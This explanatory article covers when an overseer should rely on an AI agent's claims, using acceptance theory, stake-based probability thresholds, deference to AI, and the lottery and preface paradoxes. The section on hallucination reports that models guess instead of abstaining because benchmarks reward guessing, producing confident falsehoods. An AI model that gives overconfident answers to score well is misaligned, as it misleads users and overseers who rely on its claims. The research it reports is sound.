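# When an overseer should accept an AI system's claims, given that any one of them may be false

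## What it means to accept a claim from a fallible system

An overseer is the person or organisation that decides which of an AI system's claims to rely on. A system that summarises documents, writes code or investigates a question produces many claims. Checking all of them would undo most of the benefit of handing over the work, but relying on all of them means relying on some false ones, since no current system is free of error. Deciding when to rely on a claim is partly a statistical problem and partly a problem in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. Epistemologists have argued since the 1960s about how a person can reasonably hold many claims while being nearly sure that some of them are wrong.

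In one example, an AI agent (a model that works through a long task largely on its own) reads a company's contracts and correspondence and returns a report of 200 claims, each 99% likely to be true. The main conclusion, that the company can leave a supply agreement early without penalty, depends on a chain of 40 of those claims, about what the agreement provides, which amendments took effect and when each party gave notice.

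On average, two of the 200 claims are false (200 × 0.01). If errors are independent of one another, the chance that the whole report is free of error is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The chance that all 40 steps behind the main conclusion are correct is 0.99^40, or about 67%. The overseer can therefore be 99% sure of a claim picked at random, yet there is about a one in three chance that the argument for the main conclusion contains a mistake.

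### Acceptance, belief, credence and provisional use

Accepting a claim is different from believing it. *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (Cohen, 1992) treats belief as a passive feeling and acceptance as an active policy. In the definitions quoted from it in Dellsén's *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, someone who believes a claim is disposed "normally to feel it true" when the subject comes up. Someone who accepts it has "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it, and so uses it as a premise in deciding how to act or reason in some setting, whatever they feel about it. People can choose to adopt or drop the policy, but they can't choose to have the feeling. A defence attorney may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of the trial but not when deciding whether to take the case.

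Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, reached a similar distinction through the study of action. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context but not in another. A person may also believe something without accepting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives an example from Bratman. Someone about to climb a ladder may sincerely believe that it is stable, but so much depends on it that they don't accept that it is stable until they have tested it.

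These examples concern attorneys and people on ladders, but they can be extended to the overseer of an AI system. Suppose one of the 200 claims is that the supply agreement has a notice period of ninety days. The overseer might accept this for setting a calendar reminder but not for sending a termination letter, while being equally confident of it in both cases. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, journal editors in the twentieth century began to require that a hypothesis reach a certain level on statistical tests, and people acknowledged that the level might have to rise where accepting a false hypothesis would have serious consequences.

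Soter explains in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* that for Cohen, a person accepts whatever they use as a premise, whether or not they believe it, whereas for Bratman, people reason from their beliefs by default and acceptance adjusts that default. Soter follows Bratman and infers that acceptance takes effort, because a person has to notice each place where the unwanted belief would enter their reasoning and block it there, and will slip back when distracted. Soter supports this by analogy with psychological research on how people regulate their emotions. If Soter is right, an overseer who has read a persuasive claim and resolved not to rely on it until someone checks it may still rely on it in later decisions.

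Cohen's broader usage is more convenient for an overseer, who needs to track which claims enter a decision unchecked, whether or not anyone believes them. Accepting a claim therefore means treating it as true for a given purpose without further checking.

Credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. A person who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open. On the standard account, they should pay no more than 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is open. Acceptance, unlike credence, does not come in degrees. A person either relies on the ninety days and sends the termination letter or does not send it.

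Using a claim provisionally is weaker than accepting it. In *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, Alston describes a defensive captain in American football who must guess the opponents' next play. The captain can accept that the play will be a plunge through the middle and line up the players accordingly, or can line them up that way on a working assumption, without taking a stand on whether it is true. Dellsén points out that assuming a claim in order to derive a contradiction from it is not acceptance either, because it involves no general policy of treating the claim as given.

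Accounts of acceptance differ on how firm the commitment must be. Alston holds that to accept a claim is to regard it as true. Sanders (2019), in *Commitments of Rationality*, allows that it may only mean being ready to regard the claim as plausible or practically useful. The stricter definition serves an overseer better, because under the looser one, a note that a colleague had "accepted" a claim would leave it unclear whether the claim still needed checking.

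The four attitudes open up different next steps, which the claim about the notice period can illustrate.

| Attitude to "the notice period is ninety days" | What the overseer can do next |
|---|---|
| Belief | Nothing in particular follows. The claim seems true, but the overseer may still want it checked before anything depends on it. |
| Credence of 0.99 | Weigh the cost of an error against the cost of a check, and decide which claims to check first. |
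| Provisional use | Draft a timetable from it or trace its consequences, with the check still to be done. |
| Acceptance | Stop checking, act on the claim, and use it as a premise for further claims, all within the purpose at hand. |

Some philosophers doubt that acceptance is a separate attitude. *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* argues that acceptance, though distinct from belief and tied to practical contexts, rests on belief and is therefore a species of it. Against this, Dellsén observes that scholars regularly present papers while admitting serious doubts about their main premises. In a well-known 1998 paper on the mind, Andy Clark and David Chalmers added a footnote saying that their names appear in order of their degree of belief in the central thesis. On either view, an overseer still needs a justification for letting a claim through unchecked.

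### Probability, independence, consistency and conjunction closure

The probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1. If there is a 0.99 probability that the notice period is ninety days, there is a 0.01 probability that it is some other length. A report with 200 claims, each with a 0.01 probability of being false, has two errors on average, however the errors are related.

The other two figures in the example, 13% and 67%, hold only if the errors are independent. Two claims are independent when learning whether one is true leaves the probability of the other unchanged, and the probability that both are true is then the product of their separate probabilities. This product shrinks quickly as claims are added. *The Lockean Thesis* (Silva 2024) gives the case of 12 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.9, which have only about a 0.28 probability of all being true. Claims that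 the agent took from the same misread page are not independent. If two claims at 0.99 are either both true or both false, the probability that both are true is 0.99, whereas independence would give 0.98. Whether errors in model outputs are anywhere near independent is an empirical question.

A set of claims is logically consistent when all of them could be true together. Dellsén's example of an inconsistent pair is two claims that different tennis players will win the same Wimbledon title next year. Finding an inconsistency in the agent's report proves that at least one of its claims is false, but failing to find one proves very little, because 200 claims can be consistent and all be false.

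Conjunction closure is the principle that someone who rationally accepts each of several claims may rationally accept their conjunction, the single claim that all of them are true. Suppose the overseer accepts that the notice period is ninety days and that it began on 1 March. By conjunction closure, the overseer may accept both together, which implies that the period ended on 30 May, a date that neither claim establishes alone. The principle seems close to indispensable if accepting a claim includes using it as a premise, because most reasoning combines several premises.

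Probability does not carry over in the same way from individual claims to their conjunction. In another of Dellsén's examples, two independent claims each have a probability of 0.94, so their joint probability is about 0.88. Anyone who sets the threshold for acceptance at 0.9 will accept both claims but must refuse their conjunction. If 200 independent claims each have a probability of 99%, the probability that all of them are true is about 13%. Gaps of this kind give rise to the lottery and preface paradoxes.

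According to Dellsén, Cohen treats closure as part of what acceptance is, so that accepting a set of claims in any context involves accepting what follows from them. Dellsén defends a narrower requirement, which applies when someone accepts claims in order to explain and understand a particular subject, but not in storytelling or role-playing. An overseer who wants the agent's report to give a single coherent account of the supply agreement has a purpose close to the one Dellsén describes. Closure matters much less to an overseer who wants only a reference list for looking up one fact at a time.

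### Four questions about one report

An overseer with the finished report can ask whether a given claim in it is acceptable, whether the whole list of claims is acceptable, whether the argument for the main conclusion is sound, and whether that conclusion is true. These questions are easy to confuse, and in the example each has a different number.

Whether a claim is acceptable depends on the claim, the evidence for it and the purpose it will be used for. For the claim about the notice period, the overseer has a probability of 99%, which they may or may not consider high enough to send a letter.

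Accepting the whole list can mean two things. The overseer can judge each claim separately and may find all 200 acceptable. Or the overseer can accept their conjunction, which means treating the report as free of errors. The probability that it has no errors is 13%. A manager who wants to sign a statement that everything in the report is correct needs to accept the conjunction, but a reader who wants the date of one amendment needs to accept only the claim that gives it.

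An argument is sound when its premises are all true and its conclusion follows from them. Suppose the agent's reasoning has no gaps, so that the 40 claims in the chain, if true, guarantee that the company can leave without penalty. The argument is then sound exactly when all 40 are true, which has a probability of 67%. The other 160 claims don't affect its soundness. If the overseer checked the 40 and found them all true, they would know the argument was sound, even though the chance that the other 160 were all true would still be only about 20%.

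The conclusion can be true even if the argument is unsound, since the company may be free to leave for a reason the agent never found. Let q be the probability that the conclusion is true given that at least one of the 40 steps is false. The conclusion then has probability 0.67 + 0.33q, which is about 83% if q is one half. The 67% is therefore a lower bound, and the overseer needs some idea of q to estimate the probability more closely.

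Keeping the questions apart also helps the overseer decide what to do after finding an error. A false claim outside the chain means the report contains an error, but assuming independence, the argument for the main conclusion is as likely to be sound as before. A false claim inside the chain makes the argument unsound, which removes the agent's reason for the conclusion but doesn't show that the company has to pay.

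### Three accounts of acceptability

Philosophers disagree about what makes even a single claim acceptable. They developed the main accounts to explain rational or justified belief, so applying them to an overseer's acceptance of model outputs extends them beyond their original purpose.

- Under the threshold rule, which philosophers call the Lockean thesis when they state it for belief, the overseer should accept a claim if and only if its probability reaches a fixed level below 1.
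- On the account based on normic support, the overseer may accept a claim when, given the evidence, its being false would be abnormal and would need special explanation.
- On the account based on knowledge, the overseer may accept a claim when the overseer is in a position to know that it is true.

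## Accepting a claim when it is probable enough

The philosopher Richard Foley stated the threshold rule for belief in the early 1990s and called it the Lockean thesis, after remarks in John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. Foley, as quoted by Silva, describes talk of belief as "a simple way of categorizing our degree of confidence". On this view, someone believes a claim if they are confident enough of it, much as someone is tall if their height passes some vague mark. If so, evidence that makes it rational to be highly confident of a claim also makes it rational to believe it. Foley thought the cruder category worth keeping because many occasions call for a plain answer. A juror, for example, has to vote for or against conviction and can't give a probability instead.

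Silva splits the thesis into two claims, that high probability is necessary for rational belief and that it is sufficient. Critics use the preface paradox against necessity and the lottery paradox against sufficiency. They also object to sufficiency by arguing that merely statistical evidence can justify great confidence but not belief. Evidence is merely statistical when it makes a claim very likely but doesn't entail it, doesn't support it as the best explanation of something, and doesn't come from a source such as perception or memory. An overseer has only this kind of evidence for a claim if their only reason to accept it is that 99% of the agent's claims are true.

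Supporters of the rule also disagree among themselves about where the threshold lies. According to Silva, they agree on little more than that it is somewhere between 0.5 and 1, and they dispute whether it is the same in every context. Foley's argument can't settle this for an overseer, because it concerns belief rather than reliance. A person can be highly confident that a ladder is stable and still not rely on it. An overseer can get a more definite answer by weighing the possible gains and losses from relying on a claim.

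### Setting the threshold from the stakes

Suppose that relying on a claim brings a benefit B if the claim is true and a loss L if it is false, both measured against what would happen if the overseer set the claim aside. If the claim has probability p, relying on it is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average, and setting it aside is worth zero. The overseer should therefore rely on the claim when

p > L / (L + B).

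Suppose an AI system claims that the supply agreement has a notice period of ninety days. If the claim is true, a termination letter that relies on it saves the company £50,000. If it is false, the letter puts the company in breach and costs it £950,000. The threshold for accepting the claim is 950,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.95. If the claim has a probability of 0.99, it is above the threshold, and relying on it gains the company £49,500 − £9,500 = £40,000 on average. If a breach would cost £9,950,000 instead, the threshold rises to 0.995. The same claim is then below the threshold, and sending the letter loses £50,000 on average.

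The probability threshold for accepting a claim depends only on the ratio of the loss if the claim is false to the benefit if it is true. The threshold is 0.5 when the loss equals the benefit, 0.9 when the loss is nine times the benefit, and 0.99 when it is 99 times the benefit. Each purpose has its own fixed threshold, so an overseer can accept the ninety-day figure for a calendar reminder but not for a letter.

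Very high thresholds are hard to apply because few overseers can tell a probability of 0.999 from one of 0.99. To be 95% confident that a system's error rate is below 1 in 1,000, an overseer would need to see about 3,000 of its claims checked without an error. When a mistake would be serious enough to require such a high threshold, checking the claim usually makes more sense than refining the estimate.

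### When to pay for a check

Suppose a perfect check costs c. An overseer who checks first gets the benefit if the claim is true and avoids the loss if it is false, so checking is worth pB − c. Relying on the claim unchecked is better than checking it when

(1 − p)L < c.

If the claim is true, the overseer gets the benefit with or without the check, so the benefit doesn't affect whether to check. The only reason to check is to prevent the loss from accepting a false claim.

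In the original case, the expected loss from relying on the ninety-day period is 0.01 × £950,000 = £9,500. If a lawyer can read the agreement and confirm the period for £1,000, the overseer should pay, even though the claim's probability exceeds the threshold of 0.95. The expected gain is £48,500 from checking first, compared with £40,000 from sending the letter straight away.

| Use of the claim (probability 0.99) | Benefit if true | Loss if false | Threshold without a check | Expected loss if unchecked | Best choice with a £1,000 check |
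|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar reminder | £50 | £50 | 0.5 | £0.50 | Rely on it unchecked |
| Termination letter | £50,000 | £950,000 | 0.95 | £9,500 | Check |
| Termination letter, costlier breach | £50,000 | £9,950,000 | 0.995 | £99,500 | Check |

When a check is cheap, a claim must be more probable before the overseer should accept it unchecked. With the lawyer available, the overseer should send the first letter unchecked only if the claim's probability exceeds 1 − c/L, or about 0.999. Below that, the check is worth buying even for a doubtful claim, as long as its probability is above c/B, which here is 0.02. If a check costs more than LB/(L + B), here £47,500, it is never worth buying, and the overseer should use the simple threshold again.

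Real checks miss some errors. If the lawyer catches only 80% of false claims and never rejects a true one, the check prevents an expected loss of £7,600, compared with £9,500 for a perfect check. That is still more than the fee. A second run of the same model may catch far fewer false claims, because it may repeat the original mistake.

By the same reasoning, an overseer with a limited budget should rank the agent's 200 claims by (1 − p)L divided by the cost of the check, and start with the highest. A claim that the main conclusion depends on may deserve a check even at a probability of 0.99, while a date that nobody will use can go unchecked at 0.9. This ranking counts each claim's losses separately, so it needs adjusting when several claims support one decision and an error in any of them would do the same damage.

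### Whether stakes belong in acceptance

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that even scientists have to consider the consequences of a mistake when they accept a hypothesis, although those consequences have no bearing on whether it is true. Evidence never proves a hypothesis outright, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, anyone would demand better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

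Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to accept them. A physician deciding whether to vaccinate a child and a veterinarian deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey may both need to know whether a batch of polio vaccine is safe, but a scientist could not suit them both with a single decision to accept that it is. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value.

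Neither philosopher was writing about AI, but their dispute bears on how an overseer should divide the work with an AI system. Jeffrey's argument favours having the system report how likely each claim is and leaving acceptance to the people who know what they will use the claim for. Like the physician, those people have to weigh the stakes. But as Rudner's answer suggests, they also rely on the reported probability, which may be wrong.

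Another version of the threshold rule leaves out practical stakes. *Dr. Truthlove* (Easwaran, 2015) describes a character who loves believing truths and hates believing falsehoods. She scores R for each true belief, −W for each false one, and 0 for a claim she doesn't believe. Believing a claim with probability p then has an expected score of pR − (1 − p)W, so she does best to believe exactly the claims whose probability exceeds W/(R + W). This is the stakes formula with the values of truth and error in place of money. Easwaran assumes that W is at least as large as R. Otherwise, on every question, even a coin toss, she would do better to believe either a claim or its denial than to believe neither.

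Easwaran also shows that no other set of beliefs would score at least as well as one chosen in this way in every possible case and better in at least one. This holds provided that every possibility the believer leaves open has a probability above zero. The beliefs may still be jointly inconsistent, as in the lottery and preface paradoxes. Kevin Dorst argued along similar lines in 2019 that people who aim at accurate beliefs should follow a threshold rule.

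The epistemic version does not specify the ratio of W to R. Easwaran follows William James in treating it as part of a person's temperament, which makes some inquirers bolder than others. That may be reasonable for private belief, but an overseer acts on behalf of other people and can usually set the ratio according to how they will use the claim. The epistemic version is most useful when an overseer records claims for readers whose purposes are still unknown, and even then those readers would benefit from having the probabilities as well.

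### Which probability counts

All of these rules depend on the probability that a particular claim is true, given everything the overseer knows about it. That probability can be very different from the system's track record, which is easy to use in its place.

Suppose a detector checks programs for a flaw that occurs in 1 program in 1,000. It gives the right verdict on 99% of flawed programs and 99% of sound ones. Out of 100,000 programs, 100 have the flaw, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 sound programs, which is 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged programs have the flaw, so a report of a flaw is right about 9% of the time. A report of no flaw is right more than 99.99% of the time.

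This is an application of Bayes's theorem. Scientific American's *Bayes's Theorem* states that the probability of a claim given new evidence equals its probability without that evidence, multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and divided by the probability of the evidence overall. The probability that a flagged program has the flaw is therefore 0.001 × 0.99 / 0.01098, or about 0.09. If the flaw occurred in 1 program in 10, the same report would be right about 92% of the time. An overseer should therefore be more careful with a system's surprising claims than with its routine ones, even if the system is equally good at both.

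An average can also hide differences between easy and hard claims. Suppose the overseer knows only that 99% of the claims in reports like the agent's are true. Perhaps 180 of the 200 claims copy names and dates from the documents and are each 99.9% likely to be true, while the other 20 interpret ambiguous clauses and are each about 91% likely. The expected number of errors is still about two, but the interpretive claims are below the 0.95 required for the termination letter. If the notice period depends on how an amendment is read, the overseer should use the figure for interpretive claims.

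### Replacing one's own judgement or weighing it

The overseer's evidence often includes their own opinion. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers what to do with that opinion when an AI system is an "artificial epistemic authority", meaning that it is in a substantially better position than its user to reach the truth in some domain. Under what Lange calls AI preemptionism, the system's output should replace the user's own reasons. Lange defends the total evidence view, under which the user should add the output to those reasons and weigh them together.

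The main argument for replacement is that if a system is reliably more accurate than its user, a user who mixes in their own opinion will sometimes move away from a right answer, and will be less accurate overall than one who just follows the system. Lange objects that a system may have missed something the user knows, and that its general success can lead people to assume it has already taken their reasons into account. Users who discard their own reasons may also be left with none, because many systems give a verdict without an explanation that users can follow. And people who always defer may lose the skill to notice when the system is wrong.

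Under Lange's own rule, users should still defer to such an authority by default, unless the claim lies outside the domain where the system was validated, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider. The last exception applies to an overseer who holds a signed amendment that the agent never received. The agent's record on complete files is little evidence of its reliability on this incomplete one.

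A calculation shows how far the track-record argument holds. Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely at the outset, the system is right 95% of the time, the overseer is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the system is right with probability (0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8), or about 83%, so an overseer who overruled it would usually be making a mistake, as the argument for replacement predicts. When they agree, the shared answer is right about 98.7% of the time. An overseer who ignored their own opinion would give the system's answer a 95% probability in both cases. Weighing both opinions never changes the preferred answer in this example, but it can change whether that answer is probable enough to act on.

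Lange concluded that few AI systems in 2025 met the standard for this kind of deference, which requires sustained accuracy in a domain, continuing reliability checks and a way for users to detect problems. Narrow medical-imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation came close. Lange also worried that AI systems lack the signs of doubt, such as hesitation, that help people notice when a question is beyond a human expert's competence.

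### Why models guess, and how to ask them not to

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes some of this missing doubt to how developers train and test models. In the first stage of training, a model learns to reproduce the patterns in a large body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but a stranger's birthday doesn't. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which a model produces falsehoods after this stage will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

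Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but a model can still avoid falsehoods by abstaining.

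As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the question itself. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. This is the stakes rule with a benefit of 1 and a loss of t/(1 − t).

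An overseer can use the link in reverse by working out the threshold from the stakes and giving it to the system as the target. For the first termination letter, the target would be 0.95 and the penalty 19 points. If the system behaved as intended, every claim it chose to make would be probable enough for that purpose. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Ordinary calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and the share of its claims that are true. Behavioural calibration is related, but the model only has to answer or abstain correctly at each target, without stating its confidence.

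The models they tested did not meet this standard. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, stating the scoring in each question. The models abstained more often as the target rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores and would have done better by never answering. A negative score with a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of a model's answers were right, although the scoring made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 90%. These models date from 2025 and their developers have since released stronger ones, but the result is a good reason to measure how a system responds to a target before relying on it.

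In a further test, Gemini 3 Pro answered each question twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. With a 1-point penalty for errors, this raised its average score from 0.46 to 0.55. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, with no instructions about errors, the same step lowered its score from 0.71 to 0.61. A developer who chose between the two versions on accuracy alone would have rejected the more reliable one.

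Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained ignores how serious an error is. The method also suits single questions better than long reports, because their analysis counts a whole response as an error if it contains any falsehood. A report like the agent's, with 200 claims each 99% likely to be true, would usually count as an error if its errors were independent.

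### When a system doubts its own good reasoning

Developers also build systems that review their own conclusions and withdraw the ones they judge unjustified. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that this can make a system worse. Epistemic akrasia is believing something while believing that the belief is unjustified. In Agolli's example, an agent reads a library's source code and correctly infers that an attacker could exploit a function in it. A reliable evaluator finds no mistake but warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion.

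It seems obvious that an agent should give up its conclusion after such a warning. Agolli tests this with 1,000 hypothetical cases in which an agent has received one. The reasoning was good in 100 and defective in 900. The agent keeps its conclusion only when an internal signal is present, and that signal is much more common when the reasoning was good. When the agent assesses itself, it can't use that signal and relies on a different cue.

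| Agent's decision | Self-assessment | Good reasoning | Defective reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the conclusion | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Keeps the conclusion | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Drops the conclusion | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Drops the conclusion | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But letting it veto conclusions would matter only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those. If each conclusion kept from good reasoning adds 1 to the agent's score and each one kept from defective reasoning subtracts 1, the veto lowers the score from 50 to 37. As with the detector, a high overall success rate is a poor guide to how often the verdict is right in the cases where someone would act on it.

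The self-assessment is still useful for deciding what to check. Agolli assumes a loss of 1 unit for reporting a bad conclusion and 0.2 for checking a conclusion first. Among the conclusions that the agent keeps and that pass its self-assessment, 1 in 39 is bad, so the expected loss from reporting one unchecked is about 0.03 and a check isn't worthwhile. Among those it keeps that fail the self-assessment, 44 in 101 are bad, so the expected loss is about 0.44 and a check is worthwhile. On these figures, an overseer who sees a system criticise its own conclusion should investigate the conclusion before discarding it.

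The numbers are invented, and Agolli says no study has shown that any current system is built this way. The closest evidence is about whether answers are correct, not whether the reasoning behind them was good. Agolli cites an experiment in which researchers trained a classifier on a model's internal states to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The classifier scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the model's own assessment of its answers scored 0.74. Agolli also cites a 2024 finding that models asked to review their answers without outside feedback turned right answers into wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones. Before giving a system a veto over its own conclusions, an overseer would need to check a sample of the conclusions it would remove.

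## The lottery and preface paradoxes

The threshold rule applies to one claim at a time. It runs into difficulty when an overseer accepts many claims by the rule and then reasons from them together. The philosopher Henry Kyburg presented the problem at a meeting of logicians in 1959 and published it in a 1961 book, *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief*. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, quotes a later version, about a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize. The argument runs as follows:

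1. A claim is acceptable if it is probable enough. Ticket 1 has a 0.999999 probability of losing, so it is acceptable that ticket 1 will lose.
2. The same reasoning applies to every other ticket, so it is acceptable of each one that it will lose.
3. If two claims are acceptable, so is their conjunction. Repeated use of this principle makes it acceptable that all million tickets will lose.
4. It is also acceptable that one ticket will win, since the lottery is certain to have a winner.
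5. By conjunction closure again, it is acceptable that no ticket will win and that one will. But a contradiction is never acceptable.

Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, describes this as a clash between the threshold rule, conjunction closure and a ban on believing explicit contradictions. Very few philosophers have proposed lifting the ban. Lifting it would not reconcile the other two principles, because the threshold rule also forbids accepting a claim whose probability is too low. With a threshold of 0.99 and 100 tickets, the overseer may accept that ticket 1 will lose and that ticket 2 will lose, but the probability that both will lose is only 0.98. Conjunction closure permits the overseer to accept that both will lose and the threshold rule forbids it, so the two principles conflict even when the overseer has accepted no contradiction.

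The lottery paradox arises at any threshold below 1 if the lottery is large enough. In a fair lottery with n tickets, each ticket loses with probability 1 − 1/n, which reaches a threshold t once n is at least 1/(1 − t). That is 10 tickets for a threshold of 0.9, 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. A threshold of 1 avoids the paradox, but Kyburg objected in 1963 that it would leave people with almost no beliefs about the world. It would also prevent an overseer from accepting any of an AI system's claims without checking them.

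### The author who expects errors

David Makinson, who had not heard of Kyburg's work, found a similar puzzle in the preface to a mathematics textbook by R. L. Wilder. Wilder thanked colleagues for their help and added that they were not to blame for the errors "to be found herein". In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) imagines a writer who makes many assertions in a book and believes each of them. Readers have found mistakes in the writer's earlier books, so the writer also believes that at least one assertion in the new book is false. Each of these beliefs seems rational, yet they cannot all be true.

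Conjunction closure makes matters worse by allowing the writer to believe both that the book is free of errors and that it isn't. The writer could avoid this by leaving out the admission, but would then be ignoring good evidence from the earlier books. Makinson likewise says that a philosopher who claims that all their present views are correct is rash, while one who expects some to turn out wrong is "simply being sensible and honest".

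Makinson tentatively proposed separating the rationality of each belief from the rationality of the whole set. The example shows that each of the writer's beliefs is rational, including the one in the preface, but not that the set is rational, and Makinson thought the paradox came from confusing the two. Makinson acknowledged that the writer's beliefs, taken together, are not rational on this view, and that the writer would have to change some of them to make the set rational, but did not explain which ones. By 2012 Makinson was more willing to leave such a set unchanged, and was looking for criteria for when a person may reasonably keep an inconsistent set of beliefs.

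The writer of the preface never estimates a probability, so the trouble does not come from putting numbers on beliefs. It does not come from the vagueness of everyday belief either, since it also arises in the lottery, where the odds are exact.

### Whether a model's report is more like a lottery or a book

In a lottery we know that exactly one of the claims "this ticket will lose" is false, whereas a book very probably contains an error but may contain several or none. If 100 independent claims are each 99% likely to be true, there is about a 37% chance of no errors, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of more than one.

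The lottery and preface paradoxes also differ in their evidence. Every claim that a lottery ticket will lose rests on the same fact, the number of tickets, so nobody has a reason to accept the claim for one ticket but not another. A historian's claim about a battle may rest on a letter, and the next claim on a tax record. If the historian comes to doubt the letter, they can withdraw the first claim and keep the second.

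Checking also works differently in the two cases. Someone who learns that 99 of the 100 tickets have lost can be certain that the last one has won. A reader who checks 99 claims in a book and finds them all true has no such reason to doubt the hundredth. If the errors are independent, that claim is still 99% likely to be true, and it is even more likely if the checks show that the author is more careful than the reader had assumed.

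By these tests, the agent's report of 200 claims is closer to Makinson's book than to Kyburg's lottery. The agent drew its claims from different contracts and letters, and the overseer can check the passage behind each one. The chance that the report contains an error is about 87% if errors are independent, so an error is probable but not certain. An overseer with a threshold of 0.99 would therefore accept each of the 200 claims without accepting that the report contains an error. With a threshold of 0.85, the overseer would accept each claim and also accept that at least one is false, as Makinson's writer does.

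A list of an AI system's claims becomes more like a lottery when the overseer has the same evidence for each claim. This happens if the system gives no sources and the overseer knows only that 99% of its claims are true. The overseer then has no more reason to accept one claim than another, just as there is no more reason to believe that one lottery ticket will lose than another.

It also happens when the overseer learns that the list contains an error but not where it is. Suppose an agent copies 20 invoice amounts, and a comparison with the bank statement shows that exactly one is wrong. If nothing else distinguishes them, each amount is now 95% likely to be right. But learning that the 200-claim report contained exactly one error could raise the probability of each claim from 99% to 99.5%, since the expected number of errors was two. Learning only that it contained at least one error would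 lower the probability of each claim to about 98.8%, assuming independence, just below a threshold of 0.99.

Some tasks are structured like a lottery. Suppose that one of 100 configuration files caused an outage, and an agent with no evidence about which one reports of each file that it was probably not the cause. For each file, there is a 99% chance that it was not the cause. An overseer who accepted all 100 reports and ruled out every file would have nothing left to investigate, even though one of them caused the outage.

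### Giving up conjunction closure

Kyburg kept the threshold rule and rejected conjunction closure. On this view, a person may accept of each ticket that it will lose, but may not accept that all of them will. Kyburg called insisting on the principle everywhere "conjunctivitis". Richard Foley, who gave the threshold rule its name, also held that rational beliefs can be inconsistent with one another. David Christensen defended a related view in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004). He argued that logic constrains rational people through their degrees of confidence, which should obey the laws of probability, and that their all-or-nothing beliefs need not be consistent or closed under conjunction.

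Rejecting closure removes the explicit contradiction, but the inconsistent set remains. In Douven's collection, Dana Nelkin sets out a version of the paradox that does not use closure. If it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also rational to believe that not every ticket will lose, then it is rational to believe a set of claims that one can see is inconsistent. Nelkin finds this absurd and concludes that the odds alone never make it rational to believe that a ticket will lose. Kyburg accepted the inconsistent set and denied that it was irrational.

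The preface paradox is a good reason to side with Kyburg on this point, at least for long lists of claims with separate evidence. The overseer could guarantee a consistent set by refusing to accept some of the agent's 200 claims, but without knowing which are false, it would mostly discard true ones, since each is 99% likely to be true. Easwaran's scoring of true and false beliefs supports the same choice.

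### How much inconsistency a threshold permits

Someone who tolerates inconsistency needs a way to tell harmless cases from serious ones. *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief* (Hawthorne and Bovens, 1999) extends Foley's work by using both paradoxes to work out an exact relationship between what a person believes and how confident they are.

Claims that each meet a probability threshold t can be jointly inconsistent only if there are at least 1/(1 − t) of them. If m claims cannot all be true, at least one is false, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. Each of those probabilities is at most 1 − t, so m(1 − t) must be at least 1. The same minimum applies to the number of tickets in a lottery that produces the paradox. With a threshold of 0.99, an overseer can accept 100 jointly inconsistent claims, but not 99.

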